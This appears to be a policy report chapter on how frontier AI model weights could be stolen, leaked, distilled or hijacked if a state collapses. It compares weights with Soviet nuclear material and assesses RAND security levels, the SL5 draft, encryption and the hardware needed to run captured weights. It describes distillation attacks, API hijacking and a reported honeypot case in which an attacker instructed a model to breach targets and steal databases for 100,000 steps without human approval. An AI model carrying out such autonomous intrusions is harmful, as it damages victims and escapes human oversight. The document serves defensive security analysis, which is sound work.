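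If the attributions are right, two governments used the NSA's EternalBlue within eleven weeks of its release, and neither had to buy it. The NSA still had the tool after the leak, as did anyone who had downloaded it. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military, but the military would no longer have a stolen missile, and two countries could not both fire it.

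### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, the largest with 65 billion weights, on February 24, 2023. It offered the files to researchers who applied and accepted a noncommercial license. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the whole set, roughly 220 gigabytes, on the internet forum 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it on to others. Meta sent takedown notices to websites, but these could not remove the copies people had already saved.

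By the middle of March, a programmer had made the smallest model run on a laptop. Researchers at Stanford had also turned it into a chatbot called Alpaca for less than $600. They trained it on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, a technique called distillation. In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley told Meta's chief executive in a letter that criminals could use LLaMA for fraud, spam and malware. In July, Meta released a better model, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

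In late January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model named "miqu-1-70b" to Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of a model Mistral offered only through its own service. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, then confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked an old Mistral model. The leaked copy was quantized, meaning that each weight was stored less precisely to make the file smaller, usually with some loss of quality. It also contained a watermark, which might help Mistral trace the leak but could not undo it. Mensch did not demand the model's removal and suggested, apparently as a joke, that the uploader give Mistral credit. Other users soon converted the model to new formats and blended it with others. Four weeks later, Mistral launched a stronger model.

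Nobody has publicly traced a serious attack to either leak. That is only weak reassurance about a frontier model of 2026, because both leaked models were far less capable, and LLaMA had a better, freely available successor within five months. The speed with which strangers adapted the files is more informative. They had the models running on cheaper hardware within days or weeks, without the developer's help.

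Both companies had given copies to outsiders, so neither leak required a break-in. RAND counts one or two irreversible leaks of leading models, and these are probably the ones it means. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes leakage from theft, which may be why it states that no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025.

### What has happened since

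In October 2026, Reuters still wrote of few known cases of theft. The closest to a confirmed theft since then is a break-in at Fireworks AI, an American company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. Fireworks discovered the break-in on October 6. The intruders had used internal credentials to enter customer accounts. In its first notice, on October 9, the company reported no sign that they had reached model data, according to 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, an article on the Chinese technology site DoNews. A month later, Fireworks announced that the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). "Secrets" here are credentials that let people or programs into a system.

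Intruders broke in again on October 24, this time through an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines. Investigators linked the first attack to a well-known criminal group seeking money, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). 杨 adds that the attackers mainly wanted credentials they could resell. If so, they came across the weights while looking for something else, much as looters in Iraq took radioactive sources along with the metal.

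The Fireworks case makes it harder to say that criminals have never obtained weights by breaking in, but it falls well short of the theft of a frontier model. The models were unfinished, and press accounts do not identify them or establish that anyone copied a complete file. One affected customer, the software company Notion, had used Fireworks to serve open-weight models, which a thief could have downloaded legally. The intruders' route matters more for a state collapse than what they found. A break-in at a supplier's supplier put customers' data within reach, so a developer may depend on the security of companies, and countries, that it did not choose.

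The small number of known cases does not prove that the defenses are good. In December 2026, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* relayed a Financial Times report that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below the third of RAND's five security levels. Such protection may stop ordinary criminals but not a capable state. Anthropic had acknowledged in August that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and government hackers using advanced techniques.

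A foreign intelligence service that had copied a model would have good reason to keep quiet, whereas a gang would probably attract attention by trying to sell it. The public record is therefore better evidence that gangs have not stolen frontier weights than that states have not.

### Distillation and hijacking are different crimes

Distillation does not give anyone the original weights, though news reports often describe it as theft. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, and of using the answers to improve their own models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that distillation bypasses the measures American developers have taken to protect their weights. By September,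 the NSA, FBI and CISA were accusing six China-based firms of such campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

OpenAI has tried to measure what a distiller gains from a model's private reasoning, the intermediate steps it generates before it answers. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* describes the experiment, which OpenAI published in November 2026. The company trained two copies of a smaller model on a stronger model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One copy saw the exact reasoning, and the other saw only the summaries that ordinary users get. The copy that saw the exact reasoning usually did better after initial training. After further training, it still did better when both copies could use the most computation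 that OpenAI tested, but the copy that saw summaries did better with less computation.

These results suggest that hiding the reasoning slows distillation somewhat but does not stop it. They come from OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in hiding the reasoning. The company also reports that its newest safeguards reduced the success rate of one automated method for extracting earlier reasoning, which fell from 54 percent to 0.2 percent. It warns that a distilled model may acquire the original model's skills without its safeguards.

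Distillation requires a model that is responding to queries and enough accelerators to train another one. A state collapse that took the servers offline would end it, and a militia could hardly attempt it. A rival state, however, can distill a model in peacetime from its own territory, which makes raiding a data center later less valuable. A raid would still have some value because the copy may be worse than the original.

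Hijackers use somebody else's running model, usually with a stolen password or access key, and the owner is billed for it. Greig reports that Google's investigators found cases in which the fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a day, and that some organizations were charged as much as $1 million before they cut off the hijackers' access. Some groups specialize in breaking in and pass the access to others, who resell it.

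The security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service, and it received more than 127,000 outside requests, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*. One attacker sent it instructions for a model to find new targets, steal their databases and install software that earns cryptocurrency. The model was to continue for up to 100,000 steps without human approval.

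The owner can end a hijacking by canceling the key or switching off the machine, which leaves the hijacker without a model. This works only if the owner is paying attention. If the staff of a data center fled but its power and network stayed on, criminals on another continent could use its models without anyone entering the building. Their access would last until the generators ran out of fuel or somebody abroad shut it off.

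### Where copies differ from uranium

An inventory eventually revealed the missing uranium in Sukhumi, but counting files would not reveal that a model had been copied. Its owner has to look for traces, such as a record of who opened the file or an unusual amount of outgoing data. A good log can be more precise than Soviet accounting because it may show which account copied the file and at what minute. But an administrator with enough access might be able to alter the log, and somebody has to read it. Before Fireworks told customers about the models, it had a month, investigators it had hired, and police to report to, none of which an abandoned site would have.

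The nuclear comparison fails most clearly on recovery. When Russian police arrested the Podolsk smuggler, they got back the uranium he was carrying, and nobody else could use it. If he had been carrying weights, they would have learned only that at least one copy existed. Suppose ten copies are in circulation and the police have a 90 percent chance of finding each, independently of the others. Their chance of finding all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. If they miss one copy, whoever has it still has the complete weights, whereas someone left with one of ten equal lots of uranium has only a tenth of the material.

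The recorded thefts of bomb-grade Soviet uranium did not add up to enough for a crude bomb, whereas a thief needs only one complete copy of a model's weights. The need for a complete copy sometimes helps the owner, because developers can split a large model's weights across several machines or disks, and a looter who takes only one may have a fragment that does not run.

A software thief can sell the same file many times, whereas a uranium dealer can sell each gram only once. In May 2017 the Shadow Brokers offered monthly releases of tools to anyone willing to pay, according to Fortune's *A Group Linked to Leaking NSA Spying Tools Is Making Another Threat* (2017). A buyer may pay less for a file that the seller can also sell to a rival. This might help explain why the group's earlier auction failed, though distrust of anonymous criminals would explain it equally well.

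After that failure, the Shadow Brokers published their tools for free, which is more worrying for model weights. Russian thieves who could not find a buyer were left with uranium that only a state or a very capable group could use. A lack of buyers may have helped keep Soviet material out of terrorists' hands, but it would not reliably stop a file from spreading.

Developers also cannot monitor how people use a stolen copy of their model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* notes that Anthropic could detect and ban users whose work with Claude might have supported biological weapons partly because it runs Claude on a system it oversees. A thief with a readable copy could run it in private and remove its safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that legal and commercial pressures encourage frontier companies to release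 models safely, but a thief would not face those pressures.

Other differences favor the owner. WannaCry was under four megabytes, ran on ordinary office computers, and needed no specialist to operate each copy. Frontier weights fill terabytes and need expensive accelerators. *AI Emergency Preparedness* observes that stolen weights could, in some cases, let a thief use a model for a tiny fraction of its training cost. But training a closed model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so even 1 percent of that would be millions. Quantization can lower the hardware requirement, as the Mistral leak showed, though it may make the model worse.

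Encryption may also stop a thief from reading the weights. Low-grade uranium presents a roughly similar obstacle because it still needs enrichment, but someone who steals bomb-grade uranium already has the hardest ingredient to obtain.

Weights also lose much of their advantage as newer models appear, whereas uranium stays usable however long a thief hides it. An outdated model can still do what it did when it was new, so its age matters most when anyone can download a better one. Leaked hacking tools become less useful because software companies fix the flaws they exploit. Defenders can also fix some of the weaknesses that a stolen model could be used to find, but they can't protect against all of its uses this way.

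### Which Soviet lessons survive

The Soviet record is reassuring largely because police recovered most of the material in the known thefts. Readable weights don't offer the same reassurance, because the file may be on computers in several countries by the time police catch a seller, even if every police force involved is competent. The uranium missing from Sukhumi was never recovered, which was the exception for uranium but would be the normal outcome for weights.

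The evidence about insiders also applies to leaked weights. Employees took much of the stolen Russian uranium, and people with authorized access leaked the Mistral model and probably LLaMA. Many of the Russian thieves stole because they were poor, whereas Mensch described the Mistral leaker, who worked for one of the company's customers, as "over-enthusiastic". Paying staff through a crisis would therefore remove one motive, but careless or idealistic people could still leak a model.

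The contrast between well-protected warheads and poorly protected uranium also applies to weights, which can be protected like the warheads if copying them requires two people and reading them requires a key stored elsewhere. The Soviet army also withdrew most tactical warheads from the outlying republics before the state broke up. That timing would matter even more for weights, because a developer that arrived late could erase the files it found but never know whether other copies remained. A government that arrived late could still buy uranium, as the United States did in Kazakhstan in 1994, or seize it.

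The lessons from stolen material still apply to accelerators. They have serial numbers, an inventory can show that some are missing, and police who seize a stolen one deprive the thief of its use. If a collapse scattered a data center's chips, the smuggling problem would be much like the Soviet one, except that chips lose value faster and have many more legitimate buyers.

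## Which protections of model weights would survive a loss of state control

The Soviet army's protections for its warheads held partly because the guards stayed. Most security plans for AI also assume that somebody will answer alarms, check logs and pay the staff. Encryption is the main exception, because it protects the weights even in an empty building without power, as long as whoever takes the building does not also get the key.

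### RAND's five Security Levels

In 2024 RAND proposed a scale of five Security Levels, SL1 to SL5, which most later work uses. RAND interviewed 32 experts from governments, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted attackers into five groups by resources, from amateurs to the most capable states. It then listed 38 ways to steal weights, nearly all of which had already been used against real systems. For each method, the experts rated from 1 to 5 the chance that a single operation by each group would succeed against an ordinary technology company.

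RAND used those ratings to set the levels. It put the defense against each method in the level of the weakest group for which the method scored above 1. Each level also includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Access controls and, where practical, encrypted weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Guarded data centers and a dedicated system for managing keys |
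| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorists and insiders | Approval by several people for sensitive access, and two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber powers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, and four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, no back-up route to the keys, and eight layers |

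The ratings are rough, and RAND describes them as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than true averages. The experts agreed much more about amateurs than about capable states. Some thought SL3 would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best-resourced states. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies.

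The scale measures the attacker's resources and does not account for whether the surrounding state still functions. RAND does include armed break-ins and military takeovers among its 38 attack methods. For armed break-ins, it cites robbers who overpowered a guard at a Chicago data center and took servers, in the site's fourth break-in in two years. For military takeovers, it cites Myanmar's 2021 coup, when soldiers broke into data centers across the country and held at gunpoint employees who resisted.

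RAND considers a takeover fairly easy for a state or an exceptionally large criminal organization, but the cost and likely retaliation deter them. The ratings reflect these deterrents because RAND asked experts whether an attacker would be willing to act as well as able to. After a collapse, there might be nobody left to retaliate or make arrests, and the ratings for physical attacks would then be too low. A militia with no skilled hackers could carry out a takeover, which RAND's scale treats as feasible for almost no one but states.

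RAND also assumed that a state attacker would usually be foreign and would work in secret. It warned that companies will find it much harder to protect weights in countries whose own intelligence services use state power against targets at home. In a civil war, more than one faction might claim that power.

### Where developers stand

The assessments that the Financial Times reported in late 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at SL3 or below, which fits Anthropic's own account of its weaknesses. IAPS similarly found that new AI data centers were "not on track to be secure against advanced nation-state threats".

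In ordinary times, a developer that had fully reached SL3 would be reasonably well protected against most of the groups that might exploit a collapse, since SL3 is meant to stop gangs, terrorists and insiders. But SL3 needs staff to keep data centers guarded or locked at all times, sweep frequently for intruders and monitor continuously.

These ratings are judgments, because no official test for the levels exists. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the American standards agency NIST, found no established standards made specifically for AI data centers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* compares several general computer security standards with what a frontier training site needs. It covers only sites with a single owner and a single user, and warns that inference and other kinds of ownership make the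 problem far more complicated. Sites that run models for customers abroad often have those complications.

Some developers' policies now refer to RAND's scale. The *Safety Security Framework*, for example, requires measures that meet at least the goals of SL3 before the developer goes ahead with a model. It also calls for encryption of unreleased weights and stronger protection for riskier models. Such a commitment is weaker evidence than an outside inspection.

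The security of a developer's weights also depends on the worst-protected copy. *Security*, a talk on data centers and weights hosted by the research organization FAR.AI, reported that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though this was likely to become less common. A laptop can leave the developer's control without a militia seizing it, because its owner may take it abroad or leave it in an apartment when fleeing.

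### The draft standard for SL5

In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues at the SL5 Task Force published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of what SL5 would require in practice. The Task Force is a nonprofit that wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft assumes an attacker with about 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion. Senior security officers from OpenAI and Anthropic are among the contributors it acknowledges, but that does not commit either company to following it.

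Thiergart and colleagues would put a developer's most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. The network would contain "weight enclaves", each housed in a single building and limited to the machines that need to read the weights. These machines would run only software that the developer has tested and digitally signed, and nobody could write and run new code on them.

The building resembles the rooms where the American government handles secret intelligence, and the draft borrows many of their rules. Its walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell, normally without windows. Each entrance has two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind an authorized person. Only staff with the highest of five clearances may enter without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. Two people must also approve important operations on the weights. Somebody must respond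 to an alarm within 5 minutes if secret material lies in the open, or within 15 minutes if it is locked in approved containers.

The enclave also has a hardware cap on how much data can leave it. The cap is meant to make theft over the network impractically slow even if nobody notices the attempt. The right figure depends on the size of the model, and the draft leaves it open. As an illustration, suppose the cap is one megabit per second and the weights fill one terabyte, which is 8 trillion bits:

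8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 1,000,000 bits per second = 8,000,000 seconds, or about 93 days

The one-gigabit line that could carry the same file out in a little over two hours is a thousand times faster.

A security team would normally have many chances to notice the theft during those three months. After a collapse, nobody may be watching, and the cap then protects the weights only if the machines stop before the transfer finishes. If the staff fled and the generators ran for three more days, about 32 gigabytes, or 3 percent of the file, could leave. If the power stayed on for two weeks, which is how long Tuwaitha went unguarded, the figure would be 15 percent. Neither fragment would be a working model, but the whole file could leave a site that kept its power for the full three months.

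Some of the experts RAND interviewed considered such caps an excellent defense that would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the cap works only if the weights are much larger than everything else that has to leave the enclave. It may also prevent a developer from training one model across several sites, because each site would have to send large updates to the others. Thiergart and colleagues suggest moving such data on encrypted disks, but the disks could be stolen in transit, which is when a large share of thefts of nuclear and other radioactive material have taken place.

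A public chatbot could not easily run under these rules, because it has to answer millions of people over the internet. The draft is mainly for a developer that uses its best model internally to automate its own research. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) instead describes a building for running finished models. The design divides the computer system into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction. Engineers would also prove mathematically that the most important components behave as designed.

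RAND believes that developers could build such sites today with proven technology, which is more optimistic than its judgment of SL5 two years earlier. But the new design avoids much of the difficulty by limiting what the sites can do. They run fixed software, have few connections and let hardly anyone touch the machines. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use. Nobody has yet tested a full-size site in a crisis.

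### Protections that need a working state

The table sorts the main protections by what keeps them working. The last column assumes that the guards have left, the police do not come and the site will eventually lose power.

| Protection | What it relies on | After a collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Guards and alarm response | Pay, police and passable roads | Stops within hours or days |
| Background checks and staff monitoring | Courts, public records and a security team | Nobody notices new pressure on staff |
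| Rule that two people must act together | Enough staff, and somebody to enforce it | Fails if both agree or a captor holds both |
| Walls and interlocking doors | Power for the locks, and a response to intruders | Slows intruders down |
| Isolated network | No outside help | Keeps remote thieves out, and perhaps the owner too |
| Cap on outgoing data | Undamaged hardware | Slows theft by network, but not the removal of disks |
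| Protections inside chips | A guarded room | Uncertain against someone who has the chip |
| Encryption of stored weights | A key that the captor lacks | Holds |

Alarm response is the protection that would most obviously fail. A team that can arrive within five minutes must be on or next to the site, so it might still answer the first alarm after the police had stopped coming. However, a few private guards could deal with a burglar but not with a militia prepared to stay. Responders based farther away would need fuel and open roads.

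Background checks weaken more slowly. Thiergart and colleagues would repeat them every 13 months for the most trusted employees and every 18 months for the least. Checks at that interval can catch someone who gradually runs into debt, but a currency can become worthless within weeks, leaving the whole staff short of money at once. From the third of five clearance levels upward, their draft also requires employees to report foreign contacts and restricts second jobs, but in a collapsing country many of them would seek both. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet people well enough without government help, even in peacetime. Even the Soviet police state's control over its nuclear workers did not prevent thefts once that state weakened.

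A rule that requires two people for access would have stopped the Podolsk thief, who stole uranium alone over five months. It gives less protection against two unpaid colleagues who agree to steal together and share the proceeds, and almost none against gunmen who have captured both. A severe pandemic could also leave too few authorized people at work to follow the rule.

If an abandoned enclave had no outside connection, criminals on another continent could not hijack its models, but its owner might also be unable to see what was happening or lock the machines from abroad. The draft, however, allows a developer to link several secure buildings, so a headquarters in a stable country might keep some contact with a site in a failing one. How much the headquarters could do over that link would depend on the cap, the cables between the countries and what the developer had set up in advance.

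Some of the most expensive requirements would still work after a collapse but would be nearly useless. Thiergart and colleagues call for metal racks that block radio emissions, because a skilled spy outside the room can sometimes use those emissions to learn secrets. The racks would keep blocking emissions without staff or electricity, but this would do little against a militia inside the building, which would not be trying to intercept radio signals.

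### When the power fails

A data center that is running a model holds the weights both on disk and in the memory of its accelerators. Encryption can keep the copy on disk unreadable, but accelerators generally have to calculate with unencrypted numbers. A running server may therefore contain readable weights even if every disk in the building is securely encrypted.

When grid power fails, batteries run the servers for a few minutes until diesel generators start. Many sites store enough fuel for a day or a few days. Once the generators stop, the servers lose the contents of their memory, which holds data only while powered. The loss is not quite immediate, and RAND notes that capable attackers have recovered traces of data from memory after a shutdown, but this takes specialists who are on site at the right time. Looters who arrived a week later would find the memory empty and the disks encrypted.

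A power failure therefore ends the most dangerous situation for the weights, when intruders hold a site with its servers running and its administrators still present. But it may come too late. Gunmen who wanted the model could run the generators for as long as they could find fuel, and a foreign army could bring its own.

After an outage, a server needs the encryption key again before it can read its disks. In some installations, a machine that passes automatic checks gets the key without anyone's involvement. This is convenient after an ordinary power failure, but it could also let whoever restored the electricity run the model through its normal software. That would not by itself give them a copy of the weights. In other installations, a person or computer elsewhere has to release the key, and the servers stay locked until then.

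Modern accelerators can partly protect the working copy of the weights through confidential computing, which processes data in a sealed-off part of the hardware. Guo and Tomlinson explain that this can shield the data even from the operating system and the people who run the data center. RAND's experts broadly agreed that it was a strategic next step for protecting weights, though in 2024 it was not ready for everyday use.

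Thiergart and colleagues point out that the companies selling these features exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to resist. The exclusion makes sense for the usual customer, who rents accelerators in a guarded building and worries about hackers, other customers or a dishonest operator. But to stop someone who can take the chip away and work on it for months, the manufacturer would have to protect every part of the chip where data appears unencrypted. Thiergart and colleagues want such protection in future chips but warn that it takes years to develop and has to be part of the original design, so a developer could not add it when a crisis began.

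Manufacturers make no promises about the threats they exclude, but those attacks may still be very difficult. RAND thinks that probably only large organizations that carry out many physical attacks develop the skill to get past specialized security hardware. A militia with a stock of accelerators would probably fail, but a skilled foreign intelligence service that bought them might succeed. Even then, a chip without power no longer holds the working copy of the model. The most valuable thing left inside might be a key, useful only to someone who also had the encrypted disks.

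### Where the keys are

Modern encryption often uses 256-bit keys, of which there are about 10⁷⁷. A machine that tried a billion billion keys every second would need about 2 × 10⁵¹ years, on average, to find the right one. Anyone who seizes encrypted weights will therefore look for the key itself, a person who can use it, or a mistake in how the developer set up the encryption.

RAND warns that encryption alone does not stop an attacker who has physical access, because an intruder can tamper with a machine, leave, and collect the data once a legitimate user has unlocked it. This is a serious problem for an office that reopens the next morning, but encryption holds better at an abandoned site, where no legitimate user is left to unlock the machines. The attack could work again if a captor forces the staff to keep working, or if the owner eventually gets the building back. A company that recovers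 its building would have to treat every machine as compromised before anyone typed in a password.

The location of the key matters more than the strength of the encryption. RAND recommends that developers keep all their keys in a dedicated management system from SL2 upward. If that system is in the same building as the weights, one raid may capture both the weights and the keys. If it is in another country, the raid captures only encrypted disks, but the site cannot restart on its own after losing its connection. Developers who serve paying customers therefore have a commercial reason to keep the system on site.

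Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing joint control through the encryption itself, by splitting a secret between people. One established method divides a key into five shares so that any three are enough to rebuild it, while two reveal nothing. If a captor has an independent 20 percent chance of getting each share, the chance of getting at least three is about 6 percent, compared with 20 percent if one person holds the whole key. The improvement disappears if all five people work in the same building, because the captor is then likely to get either every share or none.

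Splitting the key also makes the owner more likely to lose it. If each of the five people has a 40 percent chance of being ill, cut off or in hiding, the owner will be unable to gather three shares about 32 percent of the time. A company would reduce both risks by placing the people who hold the shares in several stable countries before the crisis, provided they could still reach one another.

Erasing an encryption key makes everything encrypted with it unreadable. The data stays on the disks, but anyone without the key cannot distinguish it from random numbers. A 256-bit key is only 32 bytes, so a system can destroy it almost instantly without anyone touching the disks, whereas overwriting a one-terabyte disk at 200 megabytes per second takes about 83 minutes, and a large site has thousands of disks.

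Erasing the key works only if the owner destroys every copy, including the backups. It also does not protect unencrypted weights in the memory of a running server, on a researcher's laptop or in a copy someone made the week before. For SL5, RAND calls for an "irrecoverable key policy", which rules out any alternative way of retrieving a key. Under such a policy, neither a thief nor the owner can recover the encrypted weights after erasure, so an owner who hopes to return to the site within a month may wait too long to erase the key.

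Someone or something also has to trigger the erasure. Someone abroad can do it only over a working connection, and an administrator in the building can do it only if free to act. A device that erases its own keys when it detects tampering needs neither a connection nor an administrator, though an earthquake or a clumsy repair could set it off by mistake. Thiergart and colleagues mention this kind of automatic erasure as a response that protected accelerators "may include", but they do not require it.

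### Attackers who have AI models of their own

RAND's experts rated attackers as they were in 2024, and RAND expected the feasibility of some attacks to change. Sella Nevo, who led that work, expects in the later *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will make attackers with few resources increasingly capable. If so, a gang in the scale's second group may now be able to do some of what only the third group could do before.

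Guo and Tomlinson similarly argue that AI helps attackers find and use new software flaws faster and more cheaply. The average time between the announcement of a flaw and its first known use in an attack has fallen sharply since 2018. A working security team responds by installing updates quickly. At a deserted site still connected to the internet, nobody would install them, so each flaw announced after the staff left would stay unpatched for as long as the power lasted.

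Protections that depend on continual maintenance therefore weaken most. These include software that checks passwords, programs that separate one customer from another, and monitoring that alerts a person. Guo and Tomlinson are also concerned about the small controllers built into servers that let administrators manage them remotely. These controllers work independently of the main operating system and have extensive control over the machine. Like other remote connections, they are useful both to an owner who has been driven out of the building and to a thief working from elsewhere.

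AI does much less for an attacker who has only encrypted disks and no key. A capable model might find a mistake in the encryption software, but it could not search 10⁷⁷ keys. It also could not send data backwards through a properly built one-way device or exceed a hardware cap on transfer speed. As capable models spread, protections that need no daily upkeep therefore become more important, and these are largely the same ones that would outlast a government.

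### What the standards leave out

None of the main security documents covers what to do when the guards have left permanently. The omission is deliberate in the NIST draft, which Guo and Tomlinson limit to the computing environment. They leave the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling, suppliers and staff to a parallel project, so the draft doesn't cover a lost guard force, a long siege or emergency destruction. It does discuss how to keep a training run going when hardware breaks down, which happens daily and sometimes hourly at the largest sites. Those failures suggest that a captured cluster would deteriorate quickly without technicians and spare parts.

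Thiergart and colleagues cover the building and the staff, but they assume that help will come. They set how quickly somebody must answer an alarm but do not provide for an alarm that nobody answers. They have no plan for a site under siege, and the closest they come to emergency destruction is the optional erasure of data after tampering. Their draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, and it builds on other American rules, including those for rooms where secret intelligence is handled. Those rules may require emergency plans, but a developer that followed only the draft would not have one.

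RAND's 2024 report comes closest to addressing the problem because it counts armed break-ins and military takeovers as ways to steal weights. Its main recommendation against them is more guards at each security level. Its overview of measures for the five levels does not include destroying weights or keys when a site is about to fall. RAND's summary of its design for secure inference data centers mentions advanced state attackers but not a siege or the loss of the guards. Such a site might withstand a few weeks of neglect better than most because its software is fixed and few people are supposed to enter, but this is a guess based on the outline of the design.

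The gap may reflect what people who write about data centers fear most. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) ranks power disruption, physical attack and cyberattack as the most acute threats to AI data centers. It calls for an additional $2 billion for cyber and physical defenses by 2030, alongside at least $500 billion for computing capacity. It focuses mainly on the risk that an interruption at a data center could spread to government, defense and other vital systems, so it aims to keep the machines running through an attack. An owner about to lose a site to a militia would instead want the servers shut down, their memory cleared and the keys out of the militia's reach.

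## What it takes to run captured weights and hardware

If the owner acts too late, a captor may get a readable copy of the weights but would still need hardware to run them. One server with eight accelerators, and about 65 liters of diesel a day to power it, would be enough for a model with about a trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights). Many armed groups could afford that. Training a comparable model from scratch takes thousands of accelerators, and few captors could keep that many working.

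OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their best models, so any estimate of the hardware needed to run them has to be based on another model. On October 29, 2026, Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4, which has about 1.05 trillion parameters, according to Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026). The best closed models may be considerably larger. Gerke writes in *Large 4* that stronger models from OpenAI and Anthropic are well ahead of it in software development, and Lautier reports in *Mistral Large 4* that it ranks only fifth among open-weight models on a general ability index. The memory a model needs is roughly proportional to its size, so a model three times as large would need about three such servers, linked together.

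### Fitting the weights into memory

To generate text at a useful speed, accelerators need the weights in their own fast memory and not just on a disk. Mistral's official version uses one byte per parameter, or 1.05 terabytes in all. The server described in NVIDIA's *DGX H200* has eight accelerators with 141 gigabytes each:

8 × 141 GB = 1,128 GB

1,128 GB − 1,050 GB = 78 GB

The model fits, leaving about 7 percent of the memory free. All the examples in Mistral's technical description use eight accelerators, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*.

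The model's design reduces the computation needed to run it, but not the memory. It contains 128 specialized parts called experts, and each step uses only four of them plus one that is always active. That comes to about 52 billion parameters, a twentieth of the total. But the next step may use a different four, so all 128 have to stay in memory.

The 78 spare gigabytes have to hold the model's working memory. A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and stores intermediate results for every token it has processed or generated to avoid recalculating them. This store grows with conversation length and the number of users. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* gives a limit of one million tokens per conversation. If each token took 100 kilobytes, a plausible but assumed figure, a conversation of that length would need 100 gigabytes, more than the server has left. The same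 space could instead hold about 50 conversations of 15,000 tokens, or fewer after accounting for the memory the software itself uses.

Compression makes the model much easier to fit in memory. At half a byte per parameter, the weights would take 525 gigabytes, but Mistral's compressed version takes about 610. Most of the difference comes from scaling factors, extra numbers stored for each small group of parameters to limit rounding errors. Mistral probably also left some parts that are sensitive to these errors uncompressed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that this version runs on four NVIDIA B200 or B300 accelerators.

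Volunteers have compressed the model further. One of their versions takes about 298 gigabytes, and Lautier mentions another of 233. According to Spider's Web, staff at Hugging Face ran the model on a single Apple desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory. They must have used one of these smaller versions, because Mistral's own would not fit. It produced about 15 tokens a second, faster than most people read. Lautier says nobody has published measurements of how much ability the model loses under the strongest compression. A thief who wanted the model for difficult technical work might find that compression had removed the skills needed for it.

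These figures may understate how hard it would be to run a stolen closed model. Mistral published its model for others to use, and free software already supports it. A closed model may depend on the developer's private software, and some developers use chips designed by Google or Amazon as well as NVIDIA's. A thief with only the weights file might have to write the missing software or hire a former employee who knew it. Anyone who captured a working server with its software installed and unlocked would avoid that problem.

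### Power, fuel and cooling

NVIDIA gives the server's maximum power as about 10.2 kilowatts. At a steady 10 kilowatts it uses 240 kilowatt-hours a day. A diesel generator of suitable size burns roughly 0.27 liters per kilowatt-hour:

240 kWh × 0.27 liters per kWh ≈ 65 liters a day

That comes to nearly 2,000 liters of fuel a month, or ten large oil drums. Almost all the electricity turns into heat, so the server warms a room about as much as seven household heaters. An air conditioner that used a third as much power as the server would raise fuel use to about 87 liters a day. A group that already fuels a few trucks could supply this much, though it might struggle during a siege.

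Newer equipment needs much more power and cooling. Help Net Security describes a standard cabinet that holds four servers with 32 accelerators in total, which would draw about 41 kilowatts if each server used as much power as NVIDIA's. Older data centers would have to be rebuilt to use the densest racks, which are liquid-cooled. Running a 100-kilowatt rack on generators would take about 650 liters of diesel a day, and its accelerators would overheat within minutes if the cooling pumps stopped. Running the whole 295-megawatt Stargate site in Abilene would take 1.9 million liters a day, or more than 60 road tankers of 30,000 liters each. A militia could not supply that much fuel, but it could try to keep one small part of a site running.

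### How much work one server could do

NVIDIA has published speeds for Mistral Large 3, the model's smaller predecessor. Its newer GB200 system produces more than 5 million tokens a second per megawatt while giving each user 40 tokens a second, and NVIDIA says this is up to ten times as much as the H200 achieves. That implies about 500,000 tokens a second per megawatt for the H200, or 5,000 for a 10-kilowatt server:

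5,000 tokens per second ÷ 40 tokens per second per user = 125 users

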